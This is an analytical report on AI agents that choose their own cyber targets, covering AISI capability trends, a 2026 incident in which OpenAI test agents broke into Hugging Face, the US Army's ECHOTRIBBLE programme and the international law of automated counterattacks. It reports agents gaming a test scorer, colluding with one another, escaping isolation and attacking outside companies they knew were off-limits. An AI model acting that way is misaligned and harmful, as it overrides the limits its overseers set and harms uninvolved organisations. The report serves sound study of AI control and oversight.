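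Progress has also been faster than forecasters expected. AISI measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The newer estimate implies that tasks become nearly six times as long in a year, compared with almost three times under the older one.

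AISI found that recent models anyone can download matched the hacking skills of leading commercial models released four to seven months earlier, though it made that comparison before the jump on Zero Energy.

None of this measures the ability to choose whom to attack. AISI gave the models a network, much as the Cyber Grand Challenge organisers gave Mayhem a list of opponents. The models had to decide which machines inside Zero Energy to attack next, but they didn't have to decide whether the company was a sensible or permissible target.

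### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. In each test, an agent was assigned to attack a particular program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, inside an isolated system.

Instead, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. These numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

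About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal model that OpenAI called "highly-persistent". OpenAI told the investigators that this was a research model not intended for release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off for the test. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved.

The agents moved from a test exercise to a real company in about three days.

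| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents with impossible tasks began to exchange messages and look for ways to cheat |
| 9 July | One agent noticed a restricted collection of test records on Hugging Face and asked the others for login details |
| 10 July | Another agent found working login details that someone had left exposed on the internet |
| 11 July | Agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more joined |
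| 12 July | Many agents stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents |

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its logs. OpenAI had started the tests, but nobody had approved the attack, its timing or its target. OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time, and Hugging Face could shut the agents out once it had identified what they were using. Neither company stopped them before they copied private data.

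### How a goal became a target

ExploitGym's designers estimate that they unintentionally made 30 to 40% of its tasks impossible, because the specified flaw doesn't let anyone reach the flag. An agent given one of these tasks could pass only by cheating.

Within hours, some agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer, which required knowing how it worked. Records of earlier tests might contain clues, and Hugging Face held such records.

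Hugging Face was thus an inferred target. OpenAI had specified an outcome, passing the test, and the agents worked out through a series of smaller goals that attacking Hugging Face might help. Each step was understandable, but together the steps led far from the task. Whoever wrote the instructions could hardly have listed Hugging Face as a forbidden target without first guessing all of those steps.

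Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning about the scorer was a more important motive for the agents than stealing the answers, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Earlier accounts of the incident had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

One of the busiest coordinators pursued a more ambitious idea. If Hugging Face's servers also supplied the programs that the agents were supposed to attack, the agents might be able to replace those programs with easier ones. The coordinator assigned other agents to look for a connection between the servers and the programs. They found none, and it seems to have dropped the idea.

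The agents broke into a company to learn about a check on how they had obtained the flags, but OpenAI had no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first evening.

So the agents were good at finding things that might be useful but poor at determining whether they were. In the port example, an agent might misread one document, conclude that a foreign bank was paying the attackers, and disable the bank's computers. Its plan could be logical and still harm a bank that had nothing to do with the attacks.

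Besides Hugging Face, the agents attacked another outsider, a customer of the cloud company Modal. On 9 July they gained control of a computing environment the customer was renting, and they later used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. They attacked the customer only because its environment was a convenient place to work from.

### Who chose Hugging Face

No single agent made the whole decision. One suggested that the records might be useful, another found the login details, and others organised the attack once it began to succeed. Most of the 700 joined an attack already under way, and many took assignments from coordinating agents. For these later agents, Hugging Face was almost a named target, except that another agent had named it.

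This makes it harder to keep a person in the loop. A supervisor who checked one agent's orders might see a routine request to examine files. The decision to attack the company would appear only in the messages between agents, and there were more than 70,000 messages and files.

It also makes rare behaviour more dangerous. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would find and propose an outside target. A test of a single agent would almost certainly miss this. If 1,000 agents run independently, the chance that at least one proposes an outside target is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agents can communicate, the others may then follow it.

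The investigators of the Hugging Face attack looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours beforehand, and found that over 90% of them joined. These agents had already spent hours cheating together, so the figure doesn't show how many AI agents in general would attack a company if they got the chance. The 700 attackers were only a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched. Most of the rest never found the messages, so nobody knows what they would have done if they had.

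### Recognising a limit and keeping to it

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought the research would help and because they generally tended to assist other agents. At least one agent worked out that the files being uploaded to Hugging Face were malicious and refused to take part.

In the espionage campaign, Claude received a false account of who had authorised the work, whereas nobody needed to deceive the agents at Hugging Face. A better understanding of ownership, law or ethics might have helped in the espionage campaign, but it would probably have made little difference at Hugging Face, where the agents already understood enough to stop.

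These findings warrant caution. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used AI agents to analyse most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The findings about the number of agents and the order of events are fairly secure because messages and actions support them, but the findings about motives are less certain.

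In a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

### Other agents that left their tests

Hugging Face was an extreme case, but not the only one. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as logging in with exposed passwords.

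During a routine AISI test, agents took what AISI describes as sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. Such an attack reaches its victims through a supplier they trust, as NotPetya did through an accounting program. AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

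GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to get through Zero Energy, yet copies of it took part in a real break-in, helped by other agents and by passwords that somebody had carelessly left exposed. An agent that can choose its targets needs less skill than one that must break into a particular well-defended network, because it can look for an easier victim. That freedom is likely to lead it towards organisations with poor security, which include many hospitals and local utilities.

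AI companies cannot yet promise to prevent such incidents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to be enough as agents become more capable.

### Whether an accident in testing says anything about weapons

A military could reasonably object that OpenAI's agents were not weapons and that OpenAI had created conditions that were very likely to cause trouble. OpenAI gave many of the agents impossible tasks, let some run for days, and used a model known for its persistence. A weapons developer could avoid these conditions, write explicit rules about targets, as DARPA planned to do for HACCS, and test the agent against those rules before using it.

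But OpenAI's agents also had limits. OpenAI instructed them to use only the specified flaw, warned them that any other approach would fail, and tried to keep them isolated. The agents treated the instructions as an obstacle to passing the test, and the isolation failed.

A weapon would be harder to isolate than a test, because it has to reach somebody else's network to work. Impossible tasks would also be common in war. An enemy might move a server or repair a flaw an hour before the attack, leaving an agent with an order it could not carry out as intended. Stuxnet would usually have done nothing then, because its makers gave it no alternative. Developers train AI agents to keep trying. That persistence is much of what makes them useful, and it is also how the agents at OpenAI ended up at Hugging Face.

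The best protection is a limit that does not depend on the agent's cooperation. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a separate server rejected attacks on programs that were no longer in the game. A military could similarly route an agent's traffic through a separate program that blocks every address except those an officer has approved. This could work well for a named target, at least until the agent was running on a computer inside the enemy's network, where its traffic might no longer pass through that program.

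Address lists become less effective at limiting an agent as it gets more freedom to choose its target. Nobody can list every address in advance for a described target, and an agent looking for an inferred target is meant to find something that people have not listed. The developer could still block known hospitals or entire countries, but everything else would depend on the agent's judgement.

The Hugging Face case makes it unreasonable to assume that an agent will stay within written limits just because it can explain them. A weapon's developer would need evidence from tests in which breaking the rules was the easiest way to succeed. A military cannot use the case to estimate how often a carefully designed agent would attack the wrong organisation.

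### What would take people out of the first decision

In the espionage campaign, people made the most important decision, which organisations to target, and it took them very little time. Entering an organisation's name takes seconds, while the agents worked for hours, so letting software choose the target would have saved almost no time. The need for speed, which encourages automatic counterattacks, is therefore only a weak reason to automate target selection here.

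Scale is a better reason to let agents choose their own targets. People can choose 30 targets with some care, but a state or criminal group with thousands of agents would need thousands of targets and would have to keep replacing them. Secrecy is another reason, because investigators might trace any message between operators and their agents. Operators may therefore prefer to give an agent a broad goal and then stay silent for weeks.

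To work alone for that long, an agent would have to do much more than hack. It would have to obtain computers and money, coordinate with its copies, avoid detection and recover when defenders shut part of it down. Each of these needs can create new targets. An agent short of computing power may break into a business that has some to spare, as OpenAI's agents did with the Modal customer. The operators might have approved the main target without ever thinking about the businesses the agent would use on the way.

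It is uncertain when such agents will be practical. If the length of the tasks they can manage doubles every eight months, a simple extrapolation from early 2026 puts them between 2028 and 2030, or sooner at AISI's faster rate. Handling tasks 16 times as long would require four more doublings, which would take 32 months at the slower rate and about 19 at the faster one. These estimates assume that task length is the main difficulty. That may not hold, because the agents at Hugging Face kept a campaign going for days but were poor at checking whether it was worthwhile.

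OpenAI's safety rules already account for part of this change. A model can reach the "Critical" level for cyber ability if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal." The goal might still name the victim, so a model could reach this level without ever choosing one. But an operator whose model can turn a goal into an attack no longer has a technical reason to choose the victim. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level.

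There are still political reasons for people to choose the targets. A spy agency that wants one ministry's files gains nothing if its AI agents choose to steal another's, and a government that is trying to avoid a war will want to know whose networks it is attacking. Operators with a precise aim will probably go on naming their targets. Those with a vague aim, such as making money or stopping attacks on a port, are more tempted to leave the choice to software, because many different targets would serve that aim.

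## The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and OpenAI had not asked them to attack anyone outside it. The US Army is now developing agents to carry out attacks, in a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. Army Cyber Command, which has led the Army's network defence and its hacking of military targets since 2010, wants software that can find its way through an adversary's computers and disable targets with very little human help.

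Public information about ECHOTRIBBLE comes from two sets of documents. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), which connects Army Cyber Command with companies, posted an event summary and slides on its website. The Intercept, an American investigative news site, obtained other documents that the Army had written for possible contractors. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reported on them on 19 October.

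### What the Army has asked for

*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the timeline, based on CFIC's public pages. On 24 June 2026, CFIC and the command's technology centre held an event in Augusta, Georgia, for 43 people from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services and a US Air Force cyber squadron. Companies then submitted 65 white papers. Five of the companies gave presentations between 6 and 8 October, and the assessors chose one on 8 October. CFIC has not named the winner.

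The June slides give a prototype delivery date of about 23 November. That looks optimistic, because they allow about six months for the work and there was still no contract on 20 October. A company that started at the beginning of November would finish around the beginning of May 2027. There seems to have been no public news of a signed contract or a prototype since October.

CFIC's event summary describes a tool that moves through infrastructure on its own, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". The event page adds that it "must operate with minimal human oversight" and must work in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to other networks. A question-and-answer document that Biddle quotes describes ECHOTRIBBLE as "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and says that neutralising could mean disabling a threat, temporarily or permanently, or "deleting the threat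 from the target."

Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), summarising The Intercept's report, says the agents would hop from device to device almost like a worm, hide any messages they had to send, and delete themselves when finished. Antipov's *Пентагон хочет использовать агентов с искусственным интеллектом против врагов* (2026), a news story for the Russian site SecurityLab, adds that the public requirements include using few computing resources and being able to spot anomalies. Antipov found no public evidence that the Army already uses such agents in real attacks.

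### Which targets the wording allows

The Army's phrases are loose enough to describe several quite different weapons.

| Wording | Narrower reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets" | People identify the target and the software locates it (a named or described target) | The software works out what counts as a threat and disables it (an inferred target) |
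| "predefined triggers" | The Army enters one particular machine (a named target) | The Army enters some features, and any machine with those features sets off an attack (a described target) |
| "identifies other potential targets" | The software looks for devices to copy itself to | The software looks for more devices to disable |
| "Self-Directed Behavior" | The software picks its own route to a target that people chose | The software also picks the target (an inferred target) |

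The phrase about "identifying" targets that are already "identified" is circular. If an officer has already identified a server, the software only has to recognise it. The word "threats" makes the phrase less clear, because a threat is usually something a defender has to detect. The question-and-answer document mentions deleting a threat from a target, so a threat there seems to be something inside a machine, such as a malicious program. In the event summary, however, "threats" and "targets" appear to be interchangeable. It is therefore unclear whether ECHOTRIBBLE would remove something from a computer, disable the computer, or do both.

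A trigger normally determines when something happens, but according to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept reported that the programme's "predefined triggers" also dictate what and where to attack. Antipov likewise writes that the operator's conditions define both the target and the moment to act. People would then still make an important decision, though how much they decide depends on the condition. In the port example, an officer could enter the serial number of the foreign group's server, and the agent would disable only that machine. If the officer entered "any machine with the group's break-in tool installed", the agent would also disable the university computer that holds a copy for research. It would be safer to also require that the machine be on a network the officer has named.

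In an example in the June slides, someone uploads ECHOTRIBBLE to a laptop. The software then searches the laptop's network, "identifies other potential targets", and produces a separate version of itself for each of three devices: a Windows PC, an Apple desktop and an iPad. "Targets" here more likely means devices to copy the software to, because copying is the next step in the example and the software doesn't disable anything. The example therefore need not contradict the idea that the Army sets the targets. As with Stuxnet, the test for where to spread could be much looser than the test for what to damage.

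Even so, no person would have approved breaking into the iPad. It might belong to an engineer who takes it home and connects it to the family's network, where the agent would find more "potential targets".

The presentation describes each copy of the software as "tailored specifically" for its device. This might only mean that the software selects from versions the developers had already built and tested. But if it writes new code on the spot, the copy that disables a device may be one that nobody has ever run. DARPA hoped to verify nearly all of the code in its HACCS agents, a goal that would make little sense for code written after release.

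The request for software that spots anomalies is also ambiguous. An anomaly on a defender's own network may be a sign of an intruder, but almost anything could look unusual on a foreign network that the Army has never seen from inside. The agent may need to notice anomalies only to avoid being caught. If it were also allowed to attack them, it would be choosing targets that nobody had described.

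The most likely design is an agent that spreads autonomously and disables only what matches the Army's conditions. The wording doesn't make clear whether an officer would have to confirm the match before the agent acted, or whether the agent would stop or look for another target if the original was gone.

### Why a hidden agent is hard to recall

To stop an agent that is going wrong, a person has to learn of the problem and get an order to the agent. Both require contact with the agent, and ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements keep that contact to a minimum.

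There are good military reasons to limit communication with the agents. Any message an agent sends could help the enemy detect and trace it, and an enemy who found a channel for orders might be able to send false ones. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* also reports that the agents would keep reports minimal and conceal any transmissions they could not avoid.

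On a disconnected network there may be no channel at all. Antipov points out that, under the public requirements, the software does not have to cross an air gap itself, only to work once somebody has delivered it to the other side. To recall it, the Army would have to get a person or a device in a second time, perhaps after the enemy had become suspicious.

Delay does more harm when agents copy themselves. Suppose a single agent starts copying itself, the number of copies doubles every day, and the agents report once a week. By the first report there are 128 copies. If an order to stop reaches 95% of them, about six are left, and within five days there are more than 128 again. These numbers are invented, and a small network would run out of devices long before there were 128 copies, but they illustrate why an order that reaches most of the copies may achieve little.

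Programming the software to delete itself after a successful attack doesn't solve the problem either. If one copy disables the server, the others may keep searching unless the copies can communicate. Copies that reached the wrong network will never find the server, so they will never delete themselves. Self-deletion also destroys evidence, so if a clinic's computers fail the same week, the Army may be unable to find out whether its software was responsible.

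Developers can set limits before release that need no contact with the weapon afterwards, such as an expiry date, a maximum number of copies or a list of networks to stay out of. Stuxnet had limits like these. They are very useful, but an expiry date stays the same even if the situation changes. Suppose an officer releases an agent on Monday with permission to act for a week, the two governments agree a ceasefire on Wednesday, and on Friday the agent disables a server inside a disconnected base. A shorter limit would reduce that risk but could make the weapon useless by leaving it too little time to act. The early version of Stuxnet could need about a month for its checks alone.

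In such a network, a person is in the loop at release but probably not afterwards. Nobody is on the loop in any useful sense either, because a human supervisor has almost nothing to observe.

The most capable AI models run on large machines in data centres, which an agent on a disconnected laptop cannot reach. With the laptop's limited computing power, the agent would have to use a much smaller model or rely on fixed rules. Unless small models improve a great deal, its judgement will be weakest where no person can correct it.

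### What outside experts fear

The Intercept asked Army Cyber Command how it would keep the software from doing accidental damage, but got no answer. It also interviewed three researchers, who had different concerns.

Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant and used to work in cybersecurity for Microsoft and the US government, is concerned about the route an agent would take to its target. "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" he asked. An adversary might be attacking from a hacked American water utility, and an agent that went through the utility might take it down as well. Bot Mutiny reports that Anderson also said many small businesses, law firms and even operators of critical infrastructure have no cybersecurity staff.

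This warning is the most practical because it applies even if the Army's triggers work perfectly. A condition that specifies what to disable doesn't restrict which machines the agent may pass through. OpenAI's agents harmed a Modal customer in this way when they took over the customer's rented computers.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, called it "incredibly dangerous" to give today's AI systems a mandate to neutralise threats, because they have knowingly attacked unintended targets before. Krueger's opposition is unsurprising, since he founded Evitable, which campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but his claim about past behaviour is correct. Hugging Face is the clearest case, and The Intercept lists others in which nobody had told the agents to attack anything, including an attempt to hack the US Education Department.

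William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, said that publicly available AI lacks the deep knowledge of the world that soldiers use to recognise when an action is a bad idea. That may be true of some models, but the agents at Hugging Face knew that the attack was wrong. Marcellino's other concern, which fits that case better, is that a model may pursue its goal in a way its operators never intended if the software built around it is poor. The Army would have little control over that software on an enemy's laptop.

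Some of the Army's own researchers see a similar gap. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, argues that AI agents are changing cyber operations faster than anyone is developing the means to use them responsibly. They call the result a "control deficit".

### The agents on the Army's own network

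The Army is much more cautious about agents that defend it. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people who build and train AI agents. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* reports that by August the command had 17 teams of agents searching the Pentagon's network for intruders every day. The task force also builds the "harnesses" that Marcellino worries about, the software around each model, according to *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, published by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications.

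Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said in August that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that the command had not let any agent take a risk on its own behalf. In October he said that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

Eubank seems to use that term loosely. Ceder describes teams of agents that check in with a human team once a day, which is closer to having a person on the loop. A governance board also decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised.

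Eubank plans to loosen the controls in steps. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that he said none of the command's agents had "strayed" so far and asked how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". He was talking about rules for running, defending and attacking networks, so the same approach could eventually apply to offensive agents.

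He made these remarks on 12 October, four days after the assessors chose a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE. He was describing current work, and ECHOTRIBBLE was still a plan, so his remarks did not contradict it. But an agent hidden in a disconnected network could not check in every day. The Army will have to give up either its requirement for such agents or its claim that a person supervises all of its agents' work.

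The Army's requirements for Project Griffin, a pilot for automated defence of its own machines, differ sharply from those for ECHOTRIBBLE. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* describes the Griffin requirements. Griffin's agents would read data from the Army's network sensors and respond to attacks faster than an analyst could. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said in August that they would respond together with a human operator, or "perhaps in the future, even autonomously."

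| | Project Griffin | ECHOTRIBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | The Army's own network | An adversary's networks, including disconnected ones |
| What it does | Seven kinds of response, from temporary firewall blocks to fixing flaws | Disables a target, or deletes something from it |
| How a person stops it | A "master kill switch" that halts pending actions within seconds | Public accounts mention no method |
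| How a person reverses it | An "undo" function | Public accounts mention no method |
| What record it leaves | A complete, automatic log of every action | Few reports, and it deletes itself |

The difference is partly unavoidable, because the Army controls its own network and so can install a switch there and rely on it. But the result is that the Army has asked for the best controls where a mistake would be easiest to repair.

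Griffin is so far a small pilot, worth $2.6 million in total. The Army picked Amazon Web Services and the technology company World Wide Technology for it in October. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) quotes Pugh as wanting agents to "scale network defense and disruption". Pugh did not explain whose activity they would disrupt. The planned responses all work through security tools on the Army's own machines, so none of them would be a counterattack.

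### Whether the offence grew out of the defence

If automated response is a first step towards weapons that choose their own targets, the Army's offensive agents should have developed from earlier defensive ones. There is some evidence for this. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, predicted that autonomous defensive agents would become the "primary cyber fighters" of future battlefields, although AI was not yet good enough. Army Cyber Command is responsible for both ECHOTRIBBLE and Task Force Lexington. ECHOTRIBBLE's vocabulary of threats and anomalies also sounds like that of defensive software, and may be adapted from an earlier defensive project.

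The wish for speed is pushing the Army towards automated launch in defence. In April 2026 it held a wargame with executives from 14 technology companies, in which an enemy in 2027 used AI to attack faster than people could respond. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, Pugh asked afterwards whether human involvement should vary with the situation, with more risk acceptable in a conflict. Eubank told his staff to work out a scale of acceptable risk. AFCEA reports that Project Griffin came out of the exercise.

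However, the dates do not fit the idea that ECHOTRIBBLE came from Griffin. The Army presented ECHOTRIBBLE to companies in June, about two months before it published its request for Griffin. Different offices also run the two competitions. The offensive programme asks for more independence than the defensive one has reached. If the Army had been gradually extending a defensive system to other networks, it would probably have let that system act alone on Army networks first.

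The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes a roadmap that Army Cyber Command began in 2023, with "semi-autonomous digital agents by 2033" as a late milestone. With ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army is asking for more than that about seven years early. The simplest explanation is that AI agents improved much faster than the Army expected, and that its attackers and defenders both wanted them. An essay in Just Security argues that states now have strong incentives to build highly autonomous cyber agents, and cites the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 as an example.

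The inter-service US Cyber Command asked for $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" programme in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027. It expects that figure to fall to $47 million in 2030. According to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026), the request separates spying, attack and defence, and also covers shared work such as training models. The attack part includes "AI enabled target development", meaning software that helps to study and prepare possible targets. A person might still approve each target, but software would increasingly influence which ones that person saw.

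News reports do not link this money to ECHOTRIBBLE, and Cyber Command's AI work seems to have no single origin. "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing," a command official told Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. That makes a gradual, planned progression from defence to offence less likely, though outsiders would also find it hard to notice one project borrowing from another.

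On the public evidence, ECHOTRIBBLE probably arose alongside the Army's automated defence rather than from it. Proof that it reused defensive software would weaken that conclusion. The most similar known programme is HACCS, whose agents would also have moved between devices on other people's networks, but no public document connects the two. Amazon Web Services attended the ECHOTRIBBLE event in June and later won part of Griffin. It will not be clear whether any company is working on both until the Army names the winner it chose on 8 October.

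## International law when software picks the target

Before the US Army could use ECHOTRIBBLE against an adversary, its lawyers would have to decide whether it is lawful to attack a machine that no person picked. No treaty deals with that question directly, so lawyers apply older rules about when one state may interfere with another and what armies may attack in war. The CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* is the most thorough attempt to apply these rules to cyber operations. Nineteen legal experts wrote its second edition, published in 2017. The manual doesn't bind any government, and its experts disagreed on several points that matter for automated attacks.

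### A counterattack in peacetime

Suppose the country with the port is at peace when someone breaks into the port's computers. The country's defence software traces the break-in to a server in a neighbouring country and disables the server for two days. Nobody approved the counterattack or knew about the server beforehand, so the server is a traced target.

Lawyers would first ask whether disabling the server broke any rule. The most likely one is sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. According to Chatham House's *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks* (2019), it is unclear whether every unauthorised intrusion violates sovereignty or only those above some threshold. France says that any cyberattack by another state that has effects on French territory is a violation. The United Kingdom's attorney general said in 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle,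 not a specific rule against entering foreign networks. France could therefore consider the two-day shutdown unlawful, while Britain could consider it lawful as long as it did not also coerce the neighbour in its own affairs.

If the shutdown broke a rule, the country with the port would need a legal justification. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* examines whether software could meet the conditions for three such justifications. It also considers retorsion, an unfriendly response that needs no justification because it is lawful.

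| Response | What must have happened | Who must be responsible | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An armed attack or, on many views, an imminent one | A state (lawyers dispute whether an independent group is enough) | Force only as a last resort, no more than necessary, and without undue delay |
| Countermeasure | A breach of international law | A state | No use of force; temporary, reversible where possible, and in proportion to the injury |
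| Necessity | A grave and imminent danger to an essential interest | Nobody in particular | The only way to protect that interest, without seriously harming another state's essential interests |
| Retorsion | Any unfriendly act | Nobody in particular | The response itself must be lawful |

Self-defence is the hardest to claim. It requires an armed attack, which lawyers recognise by its scale and effects. A cyber operation that killed people or destroyed a lot of property would qualify, while stealing data or briefly interrupting a minor service would not. The manual's experts could not agree on whether an operation that badly harmed an economy without causing physical damage would qualify. The United States sets a lower bar than most and says that self-defence may apply to any illegal use of force. When Stroppa wrote, no state had publicly called any cyber operation, even Stuxnet, an armed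 attack. A break-in that has so far damaged nothing at the port is very unlikely to justify force.

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law or repair the harm. A state may take one only against the state responsible. If the hackers were criminals working for themselves, the country with the port has no right to take one. If they worked for a third government and had hijacked the neighbour's server, disabling it wrongs the neighbour. States take countermeasures at their own risk, so an honest mistake doesn't make them lawful. An attacker who uses spoofing can therefore make the defender hit the wrong machine and break the law.

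The injured state must also demand that the other state stop. In an emergency it may skip the advance notice of its countermeasure, but most lawyers think it still has to make the demand. Software could send the demand automatically, but if it arrives only a few milliseconds before the counterattack, it leaves the other state no time to comply.

Necessity looks more promising for software, because the country with the port wouldn't have to show who was behind the break-in, or even that anyone had broken international law. If the break-in were about to stop ships from unloading food and medicine, an essential interest would probably be at stake. But the plea fails if the port could prevent the harm without disabling the server, for example by blocking the traffic or disconnecting a few computers. The software would also need to establish that the neighbour didn't depend on the server for something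 equally important, such as dispatching ambulances. France regards necessity as a political decision for the government to make case by case, which seems to rule out leaving it to software.

### Whether software could apply these tests

Stroppa concludes that software cannot yet establish these things. One of her reasons is that the scale and effects of an attack are qualitative, so nobody can encode them in a program. That reason is weaker now, because an AI model can read a description of an attack and compare it with earlier cases even if no programmer has written a formula for seriousness.

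A more durable reason is attribution, since much of the evidence, as in the NSA's investigations, isn't in the traffic the software monitors. To hold a state responsible for hackers who aren't its officials, the injured state generally has to show that they acted on the other state's instructions or under its direction or control.

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, is more permissive. Margulies argues that if an all-out cyberattack hits a country's power grid, waiting even minutes to find out whether the firewalls have held could leave the country helpless. Margulies would therefore let a state do much of the legal assessment in advance. The state would test its defences and milder responses before any attack, and set its software to use force only when those tests had shown that nothing less would work.

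A state can sensibly use advance testing to judge whether a response is necessary, because it can learn a lot about its own defences in peacetime. Testing helps much less with attribution, because it cannot establish who will attack or whose server they will use.

Margulies would also give the injured state some leeway in how proportionate its response must be, and relies on a 1978 arbitration about air travel. France had refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded by threatening to stop all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The arbitrators found this not clearly disproportionate and said that such judgements could only be approximate. By the same reasoning, Margulies thinks that a country whose defence plant was physically damaged by a cyberattack could attack the control systems of several enemy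 defence plants, but not destroy the enemy's whole power grid.

The leeway would depend on precautions such as mapping an adversary's network in advance, having a second system watch the first, and helping bystanders repair their computers. Margulies acknowledges that some of these duties go beyond existing law. The airline case is also a rather generous precedent for software. The American threat gave France time to back down, which it did before the arbitrators ruled, but an automatic counterattack is over before anyone can negotiate.

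### What blocking at home avoids

Blocking the hostile traffic at the port instead avoids almost all of these difficulties. The software then acts only on its own country's territory, so it cannot violate the neighbour's. The government doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law, that a state was behind the break-in, or that the block was proportionate to it. The main exception would be a treaty that obliged the country to carry the traffic.

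The manual's experts cite a network rule that refuses traffic from another country as an example of retorsion, and Stroppa thinks software could carry out such acts without a person. The blocks that TUTELAGE applied at the edge of the US military's networks would easily qualify as retorsion, as would slowing an attacker down.

Stroppa also suggests that software could gain access to the attacker's network and leave that access unused until officials decided what to do. This would keep a person in charge of the counterattack, but it is legally riskier than blocking, because a country with France's view of sovereignty might treat the entry itself as a violation. Governments therefore have a good legal reason to automate only blocking.

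### A shared server in wartime

Now suppose the two countries are at war. The country with the port releases software that carries a description of the enemy's military communications program. The software finds this program on a server that an enemy unit rents from a commercial hosting firm, and disables the server. A clinic keeps its patient records on the same server. The server is a described target, and nobody on the attacking side knew about the clinic.

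The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. A civilian object can become one if the enemy's use of it contributes effectively to military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. The unit's use therefore probably makes the server a lawful target. But the software has found only a program, which a former customer might have left behind. The software would have to establish that the unit was still using the server and that disabling it would bring a definite military advantage.

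It is also unclear how much of the server counts as the target. Hosting firms often divide one physical machine into several virtual ones, each with its own customer. If each virtual machine is a separate object, the clinic's is civilian and the software may not attack it. If the whole server is one object, the clinic's loss is a side effect of a lawful attack. *The Law of Cyber Operations*, a 2026 review from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, lists infrastructure shared by soldiers and civilians among the issues that states have left unresolved.

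Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, not the actual outcome. Before attacking a server used by both a military unit and a clinic, the software would have to estimate what the unit would do without the server and whether the clinic had a backup.

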